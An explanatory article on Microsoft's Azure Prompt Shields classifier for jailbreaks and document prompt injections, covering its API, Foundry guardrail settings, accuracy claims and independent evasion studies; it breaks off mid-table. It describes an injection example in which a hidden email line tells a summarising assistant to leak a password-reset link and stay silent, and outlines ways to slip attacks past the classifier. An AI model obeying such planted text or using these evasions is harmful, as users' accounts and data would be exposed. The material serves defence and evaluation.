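# Azure Prompt Shields: how it detects attacks hidden in documents, and how independent tests evaded it

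## Document attacks, jailbreaks and the idea of a screening classifier

Prompt Shields is a Microsoft service that examines text before it reaches a large language model and labels whether it contains an attack. Companies that build applications such as chatbots and email assistants on Microsoft's Azure cloud can turn it on. It checks for attempts by a user to make the model break its rules, and for instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email, web page, file or tool result that the model is about to process. Engineers call filters that inspect a model's input or output guardrails.

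### Why a model can take an email for an order

A language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what follows the text it has received so far. Developers then train it further to follow plain requests, such as "summarise this page". Microsoft said in a July 2025 account of its defences that this ability makes models vulnerable to document attacks. An application usually combines outside text, such as a document, with the user's request before sending it to the model, and any part of the combined text can steer the output.

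Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, illustrated the problem with an invented example. Bob's email program has an assistant that can read his messages but not write any, and he uses it every day to summarise long threads. Eve sends him a long, ordinary-looking email. Near the bottom, she tells anyone summarising it to also find a password-reset message in the mailbox, copy its link, request a page from her website with that link in the address, and not mention any of this.

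When Bob asks for a summary, the application inserts the full text of Eve's email into a template, after a request for a summary of at most 50 words. The model receives one block of text that begins with an instruction, continues as an email and ends with more instructions. Nothing in the block shows that Eve, not the developer, wrote the last instructions. If the model follows them, the reset link reaches Eve's web server and she can take over the account. The attack works even if the assistant has no permission to send email, because requesting a web page is enough to leak the link.

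Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands separate from values, so the database never runs a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token. A job applicant can exploit this by hiding a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and that detectors, special training and markings around untrusted text all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

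Model developers wrap text in tags that identify it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some tags more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how far these tags govern a model's internal processing. The researchers placed identical web text inside each kind of tag and trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity alone. They then wrapped a whole conversation, including passages of the model's own reasoning, in user tags. The probes still identified those passages as the model's reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, the same as under the correct tags. That case study used a single short conversation, but the researchers found a similar pattern in several models for user-style text inside tool tags. In 1,000 attempts to make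 an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most. A model can evidently give text that sounds like a user's command the authority of a user despite its label, so developers have a reason to check outside text before the model processes it.

### Two attackers and two ways in

Microsoft separates the two threats by who attacks and where the hostile text enters.

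| | User prompt attack | Document attack |
|---|---|---|
| Other names | Jailbreak, direct attack | Indirect or cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA) |
| Attacker | The user | A third party |
| Entry point | The user's own message | An email, file, web page or tool result |
| Aim | Make the model break the developer's rules or its safety training | Gain control of the model's session and the user's access |

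A user who attempts a jailbreak wants the forbidden result, whereas the user in a document attack is usually the victim and may never see the hostile text. An attacker can hide that text by writing it in white on a white background or in non-printing characters, although Microsoft points out that a plain text file works too.

Researchers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in different ways. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack that defeats a model's safety training to obtain harmful content, and a prompt injection as one that overrides the task set by an application's developer, whether or not the result is harmful. It counts ordinary chatbot messages as free of injection, on the grounds that users are unlikely to attack themselves. Microsoft screens these messages for jailbreaks, so the same text can count as harmless in one test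 set and as an attack in another. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) measures the two threats separately but concedes that the boundary can be ambiguous.

### Why planted instructions are harder to spot

Jailbreaks often contain recognisable wording. Microsoft lists four classes of jailbreak in its documentation: requests to change or ignore the system's rules, made-up conversations pasted into a prompt, role-play in which the model takes on an unrestricted persona, and the use of codes or ciphers. All four can also appear in a document, where Microsoft counts them as document attacks.

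But a document attack can also be an ordinary request. Zarfati's example is a message asking for recent emails marked as highly important to be sent to a certain address. Bob could type this to give his assistant a task, but Eve could plant the same words in an email to steal his correspondence, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases has little to detect. For documents, Microsoft therefore adds six classes defined by a command's effect: manipulated information, access to systems, the gathering or deletion of data, loss of service, fraud and malware.

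The consequences of a command don't reliably identify an attack either, because legitimate mail is full of requests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants sent hostile emails to a simulated assistant. One successful entry reads like a note from a stressed colleague called Nate, who asks whether a friend remembered to send a confirmation to a contact, mentions an angry boss, and promises pizza and beer in return. The email contains nothing about ignoring rules. A classifier strict enough to flag it would probably flag a lot of legitimate office mail too. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a defence should consider whom an instruction addresses, whether the action fits the current task and whether the user asked for it. A classifier that receives only the email's text lacks much of that information.

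### How a text classifier decides

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, as a spam filter does with email. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. In a typical modern classifier, a neural network then turns the sequence of numbers into a score, for example between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text more closely resembles the attacks in the training examples. Finally, the program compares the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, it labels a text that scores 0.93 "attack" and one that scores 0.20 "harmless".

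Developers train the network on labelled texts instead of writing scoring rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the network until its scores match the labels. The trained network can then flag a sentence that appears on no list of banned phrases. David C warns against such lists because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. But the network's scores still depend on the features that separated the training examples, so it may miss an attack with an unfamiliar spelling or an unusually polite tone.

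Microsoft describes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic classifier that it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updates. When Hackett and colleagues tested the service, it returned only a label, with no score. The classifier is separate from the language model it protects. Jacob and colleagues consider this the main practical advantage of such detectors, since a company can add one to an existing model without retraining anything.

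### Detection, false alarms and evasion

A classifier can miss an attack or flag a harmless text as one, and Microsoft warns users of both errors on its *Prompt Shields* documentation page. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as attacks.

Suppose that an assistant processes 10,000 harmless emails and 100 that contain an attack. If the classifier flags 80 of the attacks and 100 of the harmless emails, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%, but 100 of its 180 alarms are false. Jacob and colleagues call this the base rate problem. When harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attacks, even a low false positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. They therefore compare detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10 false alarms in this example. A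 developer can usually reach a lower rate by raising the threshold, but some real attacks will then score too low to be flagged, so a detection rate means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

The evasion rate is the share of attacks that the classifier labels harmless after someone has altered them to fool it. Suppose a tester rewrites 100 attacks and the classifier now passes 45 of them. The evasion rate is 45%, but if the classifier had already missed 20 of the attacks in their original form, the rewriting added only 25 misses. An evasion rate therefore needs to be reported with the detection rate for the original attacks.

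### Getting past the classifier and getting the model to act

Microsoft calls a prompt injection successful only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. For an attack to succeed, the classifier must therefore label the text harmless, and the language model must then act on it. If the model acts on 9 of the 45 rewritten attacks that pass the classifier in the example, the evasion rate is 45%, but only 9% of the attacks succeed. A command that the model would follow does no harm if the classifier flags it and the application blocks it.

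These two requirements can conflict. A blunt command may be more likely to make the model comply but also easier to flag, while heavy disguise may get a text past the classifier but make it unintelligible to the model. Abdelnabi and colleagues found such a trade-off in their contest, where emails that the defences caught triggered the assistant's sending tool more often than emails that got through. The trade-off is limited because language models can interpret a good deal of altered or encoded text, and an attacker can look for changes that affect the classifier more than the model.

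Published percentages often obscure the distinction. Hackett and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the evasion rate, the share of altered texts that a classifier labels harmless. Ye and colleagues use it for cases in which a model complied with a harmful request or leaked a file. In their contest results, Abdelnabi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the email reaches the model, escapes detection and triggers the tool with the correct details. A 50% rate would mean a much more dangerous attack under the contest's definition than under Hackett's.

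### From Jailbreak Risk Detection to Foundry Safety

The service at first screened only user prompts. Han (2023) announced it on 15 November 2023, in *Azure AI Content Safety announces new features for generative AI scenarios*, as a public preview called Jailbreak Risk Detection in two regions, West Europe and East US. It covered the four classes of jailbreak that Microsoft still lists. On 28 March 2024, Zarfati announced a preview of document screening, and Microsoft renamed the service Prompt Shields. Zarfati also announced Spotlighting, a separate technique that marks untrusted text so the model treats it as data. Microsoft made both shields generally available in September 2024.

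Since then, Microsoft has kept the name Prompt Shields but renamed the products around it. At its Ignite conference in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) presented its content filters under a new name, guardrails, as part of Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications and agents. Azure AI Content Safety, the original home of Prompt Shields, became Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to a notice that Microsoft later added to its *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). The newest product grouping is Foundry Safety, the subject of Microsoft's 18 November 2026 post *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* The Foundry Safety product page still lists prompt shields.

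The classifier has also changed. Abdelnabi and colleagues used one version in the first phase of their contest and an updated one in the second, so any accuracy figure for Prompt Shields applies only to the version in use at the time of the test. Three tools with similar names are separate from Microsoft's service: PromptShield, an academic detector and benchmark by Jacob and colleagues; prompt-shield, an open-source software package; and Prompt Guard, a small open classifier from Meta.

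## How Prompt Shields screens a prompt and a document

Developers can call Prompt Shields directly through the Azure AI Content Safety API and write their own code to act on the reply. They can also attach it to a model or an agent in Foundry. Foundry then runs the check and can stop the request.

### A direct request

Suppose the developer of Bob's email assistant calls the service directly. Bob asks for a summary of Eve's email. Before the application builds the text for the language model, it sends Prompt Shields a request with two fields. `userPrompt` contains Bob's message, and `documents` contains a list of texts, here only Eve's email. Microsoft's quickstart guide lists both fields as required, but *Azure Prompt Shields*, a documentation page from the open-source software company Mozilla.ai, describes a program that can send either one alone.

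The reply contains a true-or-false value called `attackDetected`, one for the prompt and one for each document. Here the correct values would be false for Bob's message and true for Eve's email. If Bob had asked about three emails, the application would get three document values and could leave out the hostile email and summarise the other two. The values don't show which sentence triggered a detection or what kind of attack the classifier found.

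On this route, the service blocks nothing, so an application that ignores the value gets no protection from it. When the value is true, Microsoft recommends "review and action" and lets the developer choose the action. Its examples include a writing platform that asks the user to reword a prompt and a customer-service chatbot that passes the conversation to a human.

The request also leaves out information that would help identify an attack. It has no field for the system message, in which a developer sets the model's rules, so the classifier has to rely on wording alone to recognise an attempt to change those rules. The developer also can't tell the classifier which actions the user has approved. And if an application sends a document without a prompt, as Mozilla.ai's program can, the classifier labels the document without any record of what the user asked for. The tests that Abdelnabi and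 colleagues proposed for an instruction depend on this missing information.

Prompt Shields accepts documents only as plain text, so the application must first extract the words from a PDF or web page. Extraction usually defeats the white-on-white trick, because it keeps the words and discards their colour. But the classifier checks only the extracted text, and the language model may receive something different if the application prepares the model's copy another way.

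### What each shield looks for

Both shields look for the four classes of jailbreak wording, and the document shield adds the six classes of harmful command.

| Class | What Microsoft includes in it | User prompts | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing system rules | Requests to ignore or forget the rules, or to use an assistant that has none | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation mock-up | Invented turns of a conversation inside a single message | Yes | Yes |
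| Role-play | A persona without the system's limits, or the attribution of emotions, thoughts and opinions to the system | Yes | Yes |
| Encoding | Ciphers, character transformations and unusual styles of text | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulated content | Commands to falsify, hide or promote particular information | No | Yes |
| System access | Commands to create back doors or gain higher privileges | No | Yes |
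| Information gathering | Commands to steal, open, change or delete data | No | Yes |
| Availability | Commands that make the model unusable, block a function or force wrong answers | No | Yes |
| Fraud | Commands to obtain money or passwords, or to act for the user without permission | No | Yes |
| Malware | Commands to spread malicious software through links or emails | No | Yes |

The extra classes apply only to documents because a user may have good reason to give such commands. If an application puts Eve's email in the `userPrompt` field, Prompt Shields therefore checks it against the wrong list. Microsoft gives an example of a document attack with no jailbreak wording, a line that tells the model to announce a security breach on the company's blog. Its example of a harmless document is a short message that apologises for a delay and shares a link.

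Some of the classes are broad. The role-play class includes giving the system human qualities, so a harmless question about a chatbot's feelings could nearly fit it. Microsoft advises customers who get false alarms to check which attack subtypes cause them, but its sample response has no field for the subtype, so a customer would have to infer it from the flagged text.

### Detected and filtered in Foundry

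In Foundry, a guardrail is a named set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to scan for it and what to do when the scan detects it. Microsoft supports four of these intervention points: the user's input, an agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and uses tools, such as a web search, over several steps.

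Prompt Shields works at two of the four points. It scans the user's input for both kinds of attack and tool responses for document attacks. It doesn't scan the agent's calls to tools. If a hostile web page gets through the scan of the tool response and the model then calls a tool to send an email, some other control has to stop the email. Tool response scanning works only for agents, and Microsoft still offers it as a preview, according to Agent Security Index's directory *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, last updated on 20 November 2026.

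Foundry reports each scan result as two values. `detected` shows whether the classifier found an attack, and `filtered` shows whether Foundry blocked the content. In Microsoft's sample response, `detected` is true and `filtered` is false for a jailbreak. Foundry recorded the attack but let the model answer, which happens when the customer has chosen "annotate" instead of "block". A security team that counts every detection as a blocked attack will therefore overestimate its protection.

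Customers can choose a different action for each shield. One of Microsoft's sample configurations only annotates user prompt attacks but blocks document attacks. Annotating without blocking at first is a sensible way to find out how much legitimate traffic the classifier would stop, and Microsoft suggests it as a remedy for false alarms. But for agents, Microsoft only offers annotating and blocking together.

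False alarms are also more disruptive with agents. When the classifier flags a tool response, Microsoft says, the Foundry agent stops immediately and doesn't save the content. An application that calls the API directly could instead discard one suspicious search result and continue with the rest. Scanning also adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each intervention point, depending on content length and the number of controls.

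### What the customer must switch on

Document screening depends on several settings, and a mistake in any of them can leave outside text unchecked.

An application that sends a prompt to a model in Foundry has to mark which parts are documents. Microsoft specifies a pair of tags for this and offers optional detection of document attacks in the text between them. Without the tags, Foundry still checks the last user message for user prompt attacks. But if Bob's assistant pastes Eve's email into that message unmarked, and the email politely asks the assistant to forward some correspondence, the request fits none of the four attack classes that check covers. In June 2025 Microsoft also limited document screening to OpenAI models. Its June 2026 overview lists the feature for models and agents without repeating that restriction.

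By default, an agent inherits the guardrail of its underlying model. If a developer assigns the agent its own guardrail, Microsoft applies only that one. So if a company blocks document attacks on its model but gives the agent a guardrail without that control, the agent loses the protection. Foundry applies guardrails only to agents built with its own Agent Service, even though customers can register other agents in the same control plane.

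Prompt Shields scans tool responses only if the developer selects them as an intervention point and the tool supports scanning. In April 2026 Microsoft listed eight supported tools. Bing Grounding, Bing Custom Search and Browser Automation bring in material from the web. SharePoint Grounding, Fabric Data Agent and Azure AI Search draw on a company's data. OpenAPI and Azure Functions connect the agent to other software.

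If an agent reads email through a tool that isn't on the list, the control has no effect on that email, even though the control appears in the guardrail's settings.

To make these choices easier, Microsoft offers a guided setup that asks whether an agent calls external tools. If it does, the setup turns on validation of tool responses and Spotlighting, although the June 2026 overview lists Spotlighting as unavailable for agents. Since November 2026, administrators have also been able to use Microsoft's compliance dashboard to check agents and models against company policies, which can require protection from jailbreaks and document attacks.

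### Length and language limits

The direct API accepts about 10,000 characters at a time, or roughly 1,600 words of English. In its 2024 preview, Microsoft allowed 10,000 characters for the prompt and 10,000 for the documents in each call. TrueFoundry, which makes gateway software that passes requests between applications and AI services, still listed a limit of 10,000 characters per request in November 2026. Microsoft's quickstart defines `documents` as a list but doesn't specify a maximum number of items, and it refers readers to a separate overview for the limits.

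If a text is over the length limit, the service returns an error instead of scanning the beginning, so the application gets no label. The developer then has to refuse the document, split it up or let it through unscreened. Letting it through would make the classifier easy to evade, because Eve could just write a longer email.

TrueFoundry's gateway splits the text into pieces of up to 9,500 characters and sends each to the classifier in a separate request, so a document of 25,000 characters needs at least three. Where possible it cuts at a paragraph break, then at a line break, the end of a sentence or a space. If the classifier flags any piece, the gateway blocks the whole original request. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes how another gateway splits long prompts in a similar way, and notes that Azure bills per 1,000 characters, rounded up.

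Because the pieces of a split document don't overlap, an instruction that runs across a cut reaches the classifier in two halves, and each half may look harmless. Splitting also gives long documents more chances to set off a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces were independent, it would flag about 3% of harmless documents with three pieces and almost 10% of those with ten. A false positive rate measured on short texts can therefore be far lower than the rate on long documents.

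Other failures can also leave a program without a label. Mozilla.ai's program treats an unreadable reply from Azure as an attack, while TrueFoundry lets each customer choose whether an error blocks the request.

In 2024 Microsoft had optimised the API only for English. By May 2026 it had trained and tested its models on eight languages: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. It warns that quality may vary in other languages. An attacker can choose the language of a planted instruction, so this limit also matters to a company that works only in English.

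### Other products that use the classifier

Microsoft has also built prompt-injection screening into its security products, most of which it documents as linked to Prompt Shields. In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft described how Prompt Shields integrates with Defender for Cloud, its security-monitoring product. This lets a company's security team receive detections as alerts alongside warnings about its other systems.

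Two newer products move the check from the application to the network. Microsoft Entra Internet Access routes employees' web traffic through Microsoft's own systems, where a feature called Prompt Injection Protection examines messages to AI services. Microsoft describes the feature as an extension of its Azure technology, which the software company AdminDroid identifies as Prompt Shields. The network filter must decrypt the traffic to read prompts. In *Microsoft Entra Global Secure Access*, Müller (2026) demonstrates the setup with ChatGPT, which the employer doesn't control and couldn't otherwise fit with a guardrail. The setup requires a paid licence and a Windows device that belongs to the company's Entra directory and runs Microsoft's client software.

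The other network product is an add-on to Azure Firewall Premium that Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026. Jain and Garg state in *Secure AI. Secure with AI. Introducing the next chapter of Azure Firewall* that it integrates with Prompt Shields. The firewall can apply one policy to every application whose traffic passes through it, so teams don't have to configure their own. But Microsoft is starting with user prompt attacks, so companies can't yet rely on the add-on to catch instructions hidden in documents.

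Test results from these products are not interchangeable. A test of the direct API measures the classifier's label, while a test of a Foundry agent or a firewall also depends on which text the product sends to the classifier and what it does with the label.

### What Microsoft has disclosed about the model

Microsoft has said little about the model that produces the label. It describes the model as a probabilistic classifier that it trained on known attack techniques and keeps updating. In an article on prompt attacks, Microsoft also calls it "a fine-tuned model", meaning an existing model that was trained further for this task. Microsoft doesn't identify the original model.

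It is unclear how many models Prompt Shields uses. Jain and Garg write that the firewall's integration assesses a prompt with more than 25 AI models in parallel. This could mean that Prompt Shields is now a collection of specialised classifiers, or that the firewall combines it with other models. Outside developers have also had to guess how it works. Mozilla.ai's documentation presents Spotlighting as the published basis of the document shield, but Microsoft treats Spotlighting as a separate feature, which does not detect attacks.

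Microsoft hasn't published the architecture of Prompt Shields, its training data or the score at which it labels an input an attack. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, which is meant to explain how the technology works and where it fails, doesn't mention Prompt Shields, although Microsoft had made it generally available two months earlier. The note does explain how the service grades hateful, sexual and violent content and content about self-harm.

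The classifier also has no public version history. Each request names an API version by date, but that date refers to the format of the request. TrueFoundry's software still used the version dated 2024-09-01 in November 2026, after more than two years of continual updates. Two researchers could send the same text with the same API version a year apart and get labels from different models. If the labels differed, they couldn't tell whether Microsoft had retrained the model or moved the threshold.

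### The consequences of a label without a score

Microsoft lets customers choose how severe hateful or violent content must be before Foundry flags it, but Prompt Shields has no such setting. A bank that would accept many false alarms to catch a few more attacks uses the same threshold as a novelist's writing assistant, which handles stories where characters often give each other orders. Customers also can't pick out borderline cases for human review, because a text that barely crossed the threshold gets the same label as a blatant attack. Mozilla.ai's program reports a "score" of 1.0 or 0.0, but this is only the label written as a number.

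Customers can instead make cruder adjustments, either recording detections without blocking or, as Microsoft suggests, exempting trusted sources from document screening. An exemption stops false alarms from that source, but it also lets attacks placed there go unchecked, such as a malicious document added by someone with write access to a shared folder.

Independent researchers also can't change Prompt Shields' threshold. They can measure its false positive rate at the threshold Microsoft chose, but comparing detectors at one fixed false positive rate, as Jacob and colleagues do, requires a score and an adjustable threshold. If the detectors' false positive rates differ, a comparison may show that one catches more attacks but not whether it is better at telling attacks from harmless text or just flags more text overall.

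Outsiders must also test the service as a black box, seeing only its labels. Suppose the hidden threshold is 0.5 and a change of wording lowers an attack's score from 0.93 to 0.55. The label stays the same, so the tester can't see that the change almost worked. This makes it harder for attackers to improve a text step by step, but they can still try many versions and keep those that the classifier labels harmless.

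## What Microsoft has said about accuracy

Microsoft's launch posts, later product posts and June 2026 documentation give no detection rate or false positive rate for Prompt Shields. Microsoft is better placed than anyone to measure these rates, because it can see the classifier's scores and change its threshold. A paper about an email contest does include figures from Microsoft's researchers, which show that two versions of the classifier missed between 32% and 58% of the attacks.

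### The announcements of 2024

Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI* (2024), published on 28 March, introduced Prompt Shields to "detect and block prompt injection attacks" in real time. In a more technical post the same day, Zarfati called the service "a comprehensive solution" and "a robust defense". Microsoft's post announcing general availability that September reused much of Zarfati's text, but changed "neutralizes" to "mitigate" when describing what Prompt Shields do to threats. None of the three posts describes a test, so readers can't tell from them whether Prompt Shields catch 95% of attacks or 60%.

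Some examples in the September post also overstate what Prompt Shields can do. In one, a company that generates marketing copy screens its users' prompts, and the post says that as a result the platform "ensures all AI-generated content is safe, ethical, and compliant", which a classifier that sometimes misses attacks can't do. In the same example, the shield blocks requests for defamatory content or hate speech. But a plain request for hate speech fits none of the four classes of user prompt attack in Microsoft's documentation, and Azure has separate filters for harmful content. A customer who tested Prompt Shields with such requests would probably record misses on texts it isn't designed to flag.

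### The transparency note

Microsoft has not directly explained the missing figures, but in its November 2024 transparency note for Azure AI Content Safety, the parent service, it states that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", because performance depends on how customers use the service and on their data.

The note leaves out Prompt Shields, so this isn't strictly a statement about the classifier. One of the note's examples of a correct detection is the sentence "you are an idiot", flagged as hate. The note also gives a limit of 1,000 characters per request, a tenth of the limit for Prompt Shields.

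Microsoft advises customers to measure their own error rates, perhaps starting with 50 examples in each category, and then to adjust the severity level until they are satisfied with the balance between missed content and false alarms. A children's game might use a stricter level than a game for adults. Prompt Shields has no adjustable level, so customers can't tune it this way, but Microsoft tells them in the Prompt Shields documentation to do their own testing "in all cases".

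### Two descriptions in the summer of 2025

In its product post of 5 June 2025, Microsoft wrote that Prompt Shields and Azure's other built-in security features offer "an unparalleled level of protection", but it didn't compare them with any competing product. It also said that Prompt Shields has "contextual awareness", an understanding of the intent behind a prompt, and that this leads to fewer false positives, though it gave no baseline. The claim is hard to reconcile with the direct API, whose requests have no field for the developer's rules or for the actions a user has approved.

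The post offers customer stories instead of measurements. Microsoft writes in it that the insurer AXA prevents prompt injection attacks by combining Azure's filters with its own security layer, but doesn't say how many attacks AXA faced or stopped. An executive at Wrtn, a Korean AI company, praises how easily the company can switch filters on and off. Microsoft kept the word "unparalleled" when it edited the post in August 2026.

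In July 2025, however, Microsoft's security response team called the same classifier a probabilistic defence, meaning that it can make an attack less likely to succeed but may not catch every instance. The team added that detecting document attacks with certainty "is still an open research challenge" and that some injections might evade Microsoft's defences. For that reason, it wrote, Microsoft designs its systems so that a successful injection does not necessarily harm customers.

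The June and July posts could both be true, since a product could be better than all its rivals and still miss many attacks. But they could lead a customer to different decisions. After reading the June post, the developer of Bob's assistant might let it send emails without asking him. The July post would be a reason to require Bob's approval.

The security team was less careful in a 2024 post on Microsoft's security response site, *Announcing the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject*. The post invited people to a contest in which they would try to get malicious prompts past the classifier, but it also described the classifier as "ensuring that malicious prompts are identified and mitigated".

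The troubleshooting section of Microsoft's June 2026 documentation covers both missed attacks and false alarms. For missed attacks, Microsoft suggests checking whether the customer has assigned the guardrail to the right model or agent, whether it scans the right points, and whether Foundry detected the attack without filtering it. All three checks concern the customer's settings, and the section gives no advice for cases where the settings are correct but the attack scored too low.

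Microsoft's descriptions of Spotlighting can also mislead someone looking for accuracy figures. In the June 2025 post, Microsoft presents Spotlighting as improving Prompt Shields' ability to detect attacks, and in a list of AI security announcements it says that Spotlighting can "detect and block" them. For experimental results, Microsoft refers customers to a research paper on Spotlighting. But results for Spotlighting measure the language model's behaviour, not the classifier's detection rate.

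### Figures from the email contest

The contest paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues, a group that includes Microsoft researchers, does give detection rates for two versions of the classifier on attack emails from each phase.

| Attack emails | Number of emails | Detection rate, version 1 | Detection rate, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 25,323 | 60.4% | 67.8% |
| Phase 2 | 3,688 | 42.5% | 48.7% |

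These rates are low, but the test was hard because the contestants knew they faced defences and kept revising their emails to get through. An ordinary company's mail would probably contain a larger share of crude or copied attacks, which are easier to recognise. The table therefore indicates what determined attackers can do, but it doesn't give a general accuracy rate for Prompt Shields.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.99, so the classifier flagged only emails with very high scores. A lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. Customers don't know the public service's threshold, so they can't tell whether they would get the same balance.

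At this strict setting, the classifier flagged none of 1,000 harmless emails from the Enron archive, a public collection of mail from the collapsed energy company. That is a good result, but the false positive rate may not be zero. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless emails, or about 30 in 10,000, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in 1,000. The Enron emails also date from around 2000, so they contain no discussions of chatbots or prompts, the sort of harmless text that might confuse a detector.

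Outside researchers can't repeat the test exactly, because the classifier is a Microsoft production system that Abdelnabi and colleagues can't release.

### Where the 89% figure came from

Press reports contain a much higher number. In October 2024, SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters* reported that altered characters had cut jailbreak detection "from 89% down to 7%". The article names the security firm Mindgard as the tester but gives no source for the 89%, so a reader could easily take it for Microsoft's own rating.

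Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, reports in *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* that Prompt Shields detected 89.03% of a set of jailbreak prompts the firm had selected, before the prompts were altered. The figure covers only user prompt attacks, and Mindgard gives no false positive rate. It is also old, as Mindgard reported a weakness in Prompt Shields to Microsoft in June 2024, when the product was still in preview, and wrote that Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by that October.

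Figures for two other tools could also be mistaken for Prompt Shields' accuracy. Mindgard reports 90% accuracy for a different Azure filter, which looks for hate speech and other harmful content. Meta has published figures for its classifier, Prompt Guard, and both Mindgard and SecurityInfoWatch sometimes use that name for Microsoft's product.

### Does accuracy depend too much on the customer's data?

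Microsoft's argument against a universal accuracy figure is well supported, including by the contest results. One version of the classifier had a detection rate 18 percentage points lower on the phase 2 emails than on the phase 1 emails, and the other had a rate 19 points lower. Updating the classifier raised the rate by only 6 or 7 points, so the choice of test emails made more than twice as much difference as the update.

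Meta's Prompt Guard varied even more. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta paper, reports that it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 3.9%, on prompts that Meta had kept out of its training data. For document attacks, it caught 71.4% with a false positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues tested Prompt Guard on their own benchmark at its default threshold, where it caught 22.82% of prompt injections and wrongly flagged 2.91% of harmless texts. They counted only its injection label as a detection, and they define injection differently from Microsoft, which may explain some of the gap. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a similar drop for several other detectors, whose developers had reported near-perfect results in their own tests.

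All of this is a reason to publish several figures, each labeled with its test conditions, rather than none. Jacob and colleagues could challenge Meta's results because Meta had stated them, and customers could learn from the disagreement.

The argument also works better for false positives than for missed attacks. The false positive rate depends on the customer's harmless text. A law firm's contracts, which are full of commands, may trigger more false positives than a florist's orders. But attackers can send the same hidden instruction to both companies. Microsoft could report how many attacks the classifier caught in each language it has tested without knowing anything about a particular customer.

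It is also hard for customers to measure accuracy themselves. On the day it announced Prompt Shields, Microsoft said that many organisations lack the resources to stress-test their AI applications and that good test data is hard to build. It offered automated evaluations to help, but these measure whether jailbreaks succeed against a whole application, so they don't isolate the classifier's errors.

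The 50 examples that the transparency note suggests would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a classifier caught 45 of 50 attacks, the measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If it flagged none of 50 harmless texts, the true false positive rate could still be almost 6%. A customer would need to test about 3,000 harmless texts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the level at which Jacob and colleagues compare detectors. The results could also become outdated if Microsoft changed the classifier.

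### What a usable figure would include

Suppose Microsoft published the following (the numbers are invented): "The October 2026 version flagged 82% of 5,000 document attacks in English, none of them used in training. It flagged 0.1% of 50,000 harmless business emails. It flagged 55% of the same attacks after testers disguised them."

With those figures, Bob's employer could expect about 10 false alarms and 18 missed attacks among 10,000 harmless emails and 100 attacks, or 45 missed attacks if the senders disguised them. It could check whether the test emails resemble its own, and treat the estimate with more caution if much of its mail is in Polish. If Microsoft named the version, the employer could tell when an update had made the figures out of date. Microsoft could publish all this without releasing the model or the attack texts.

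The contest paper includes much of what a usable accuracy figure needs: a known set of attacks, a false positive test and two labelled versions of the classifier. It also covers some disguised attacks, because the contestants were trying to evade detection. But their emails don't come in pairs of an original and an altered copy, so the results can't show how many detections the disguise itself prevented.

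## Independent evasion tests: design and starting detection rates

Two linked studies tested Prompt Shields with attacks before and after they were altered to escape detection. Mindgard began testing in February 2024 and published its findings that October. Hackett and colleagues posted a larger study in April 2025. The final version, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), appeared that August at an Association for Computational Linguistics workshop on language-model security. Prompt Shields missed some of the attacks even before they were altered, which makes the evasion figures in both studies easy to misread.

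### Who ran the tests

The studies are not independent of each other. Mindgard grew out of Lancaster University, and four of the five researchers behind the 2025 paper list both as affiliations. The fifth lists only Lancaster.

Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI testing. Its summary of the 2025 paper, *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, advises readers to test their AI systems regularly. This is a reason to check the figures. The researchers made some checking possible by releasing the original and altered texts and publishing results for techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

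In February 2024, Mindgard noticed that spaces and special characters could change the labels from Microsoft's filters, and it reported the weakness in Prompt Shields on 6 June. Microsoft rated the problem "moderate", and the case closed on 18 June. The 2025 paper dates the first contact about Prompt Shields to 4 March, but according to Mindgard, the March report concerned a different Azure filter, for hate speech and other harmful content.

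### What each study did

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
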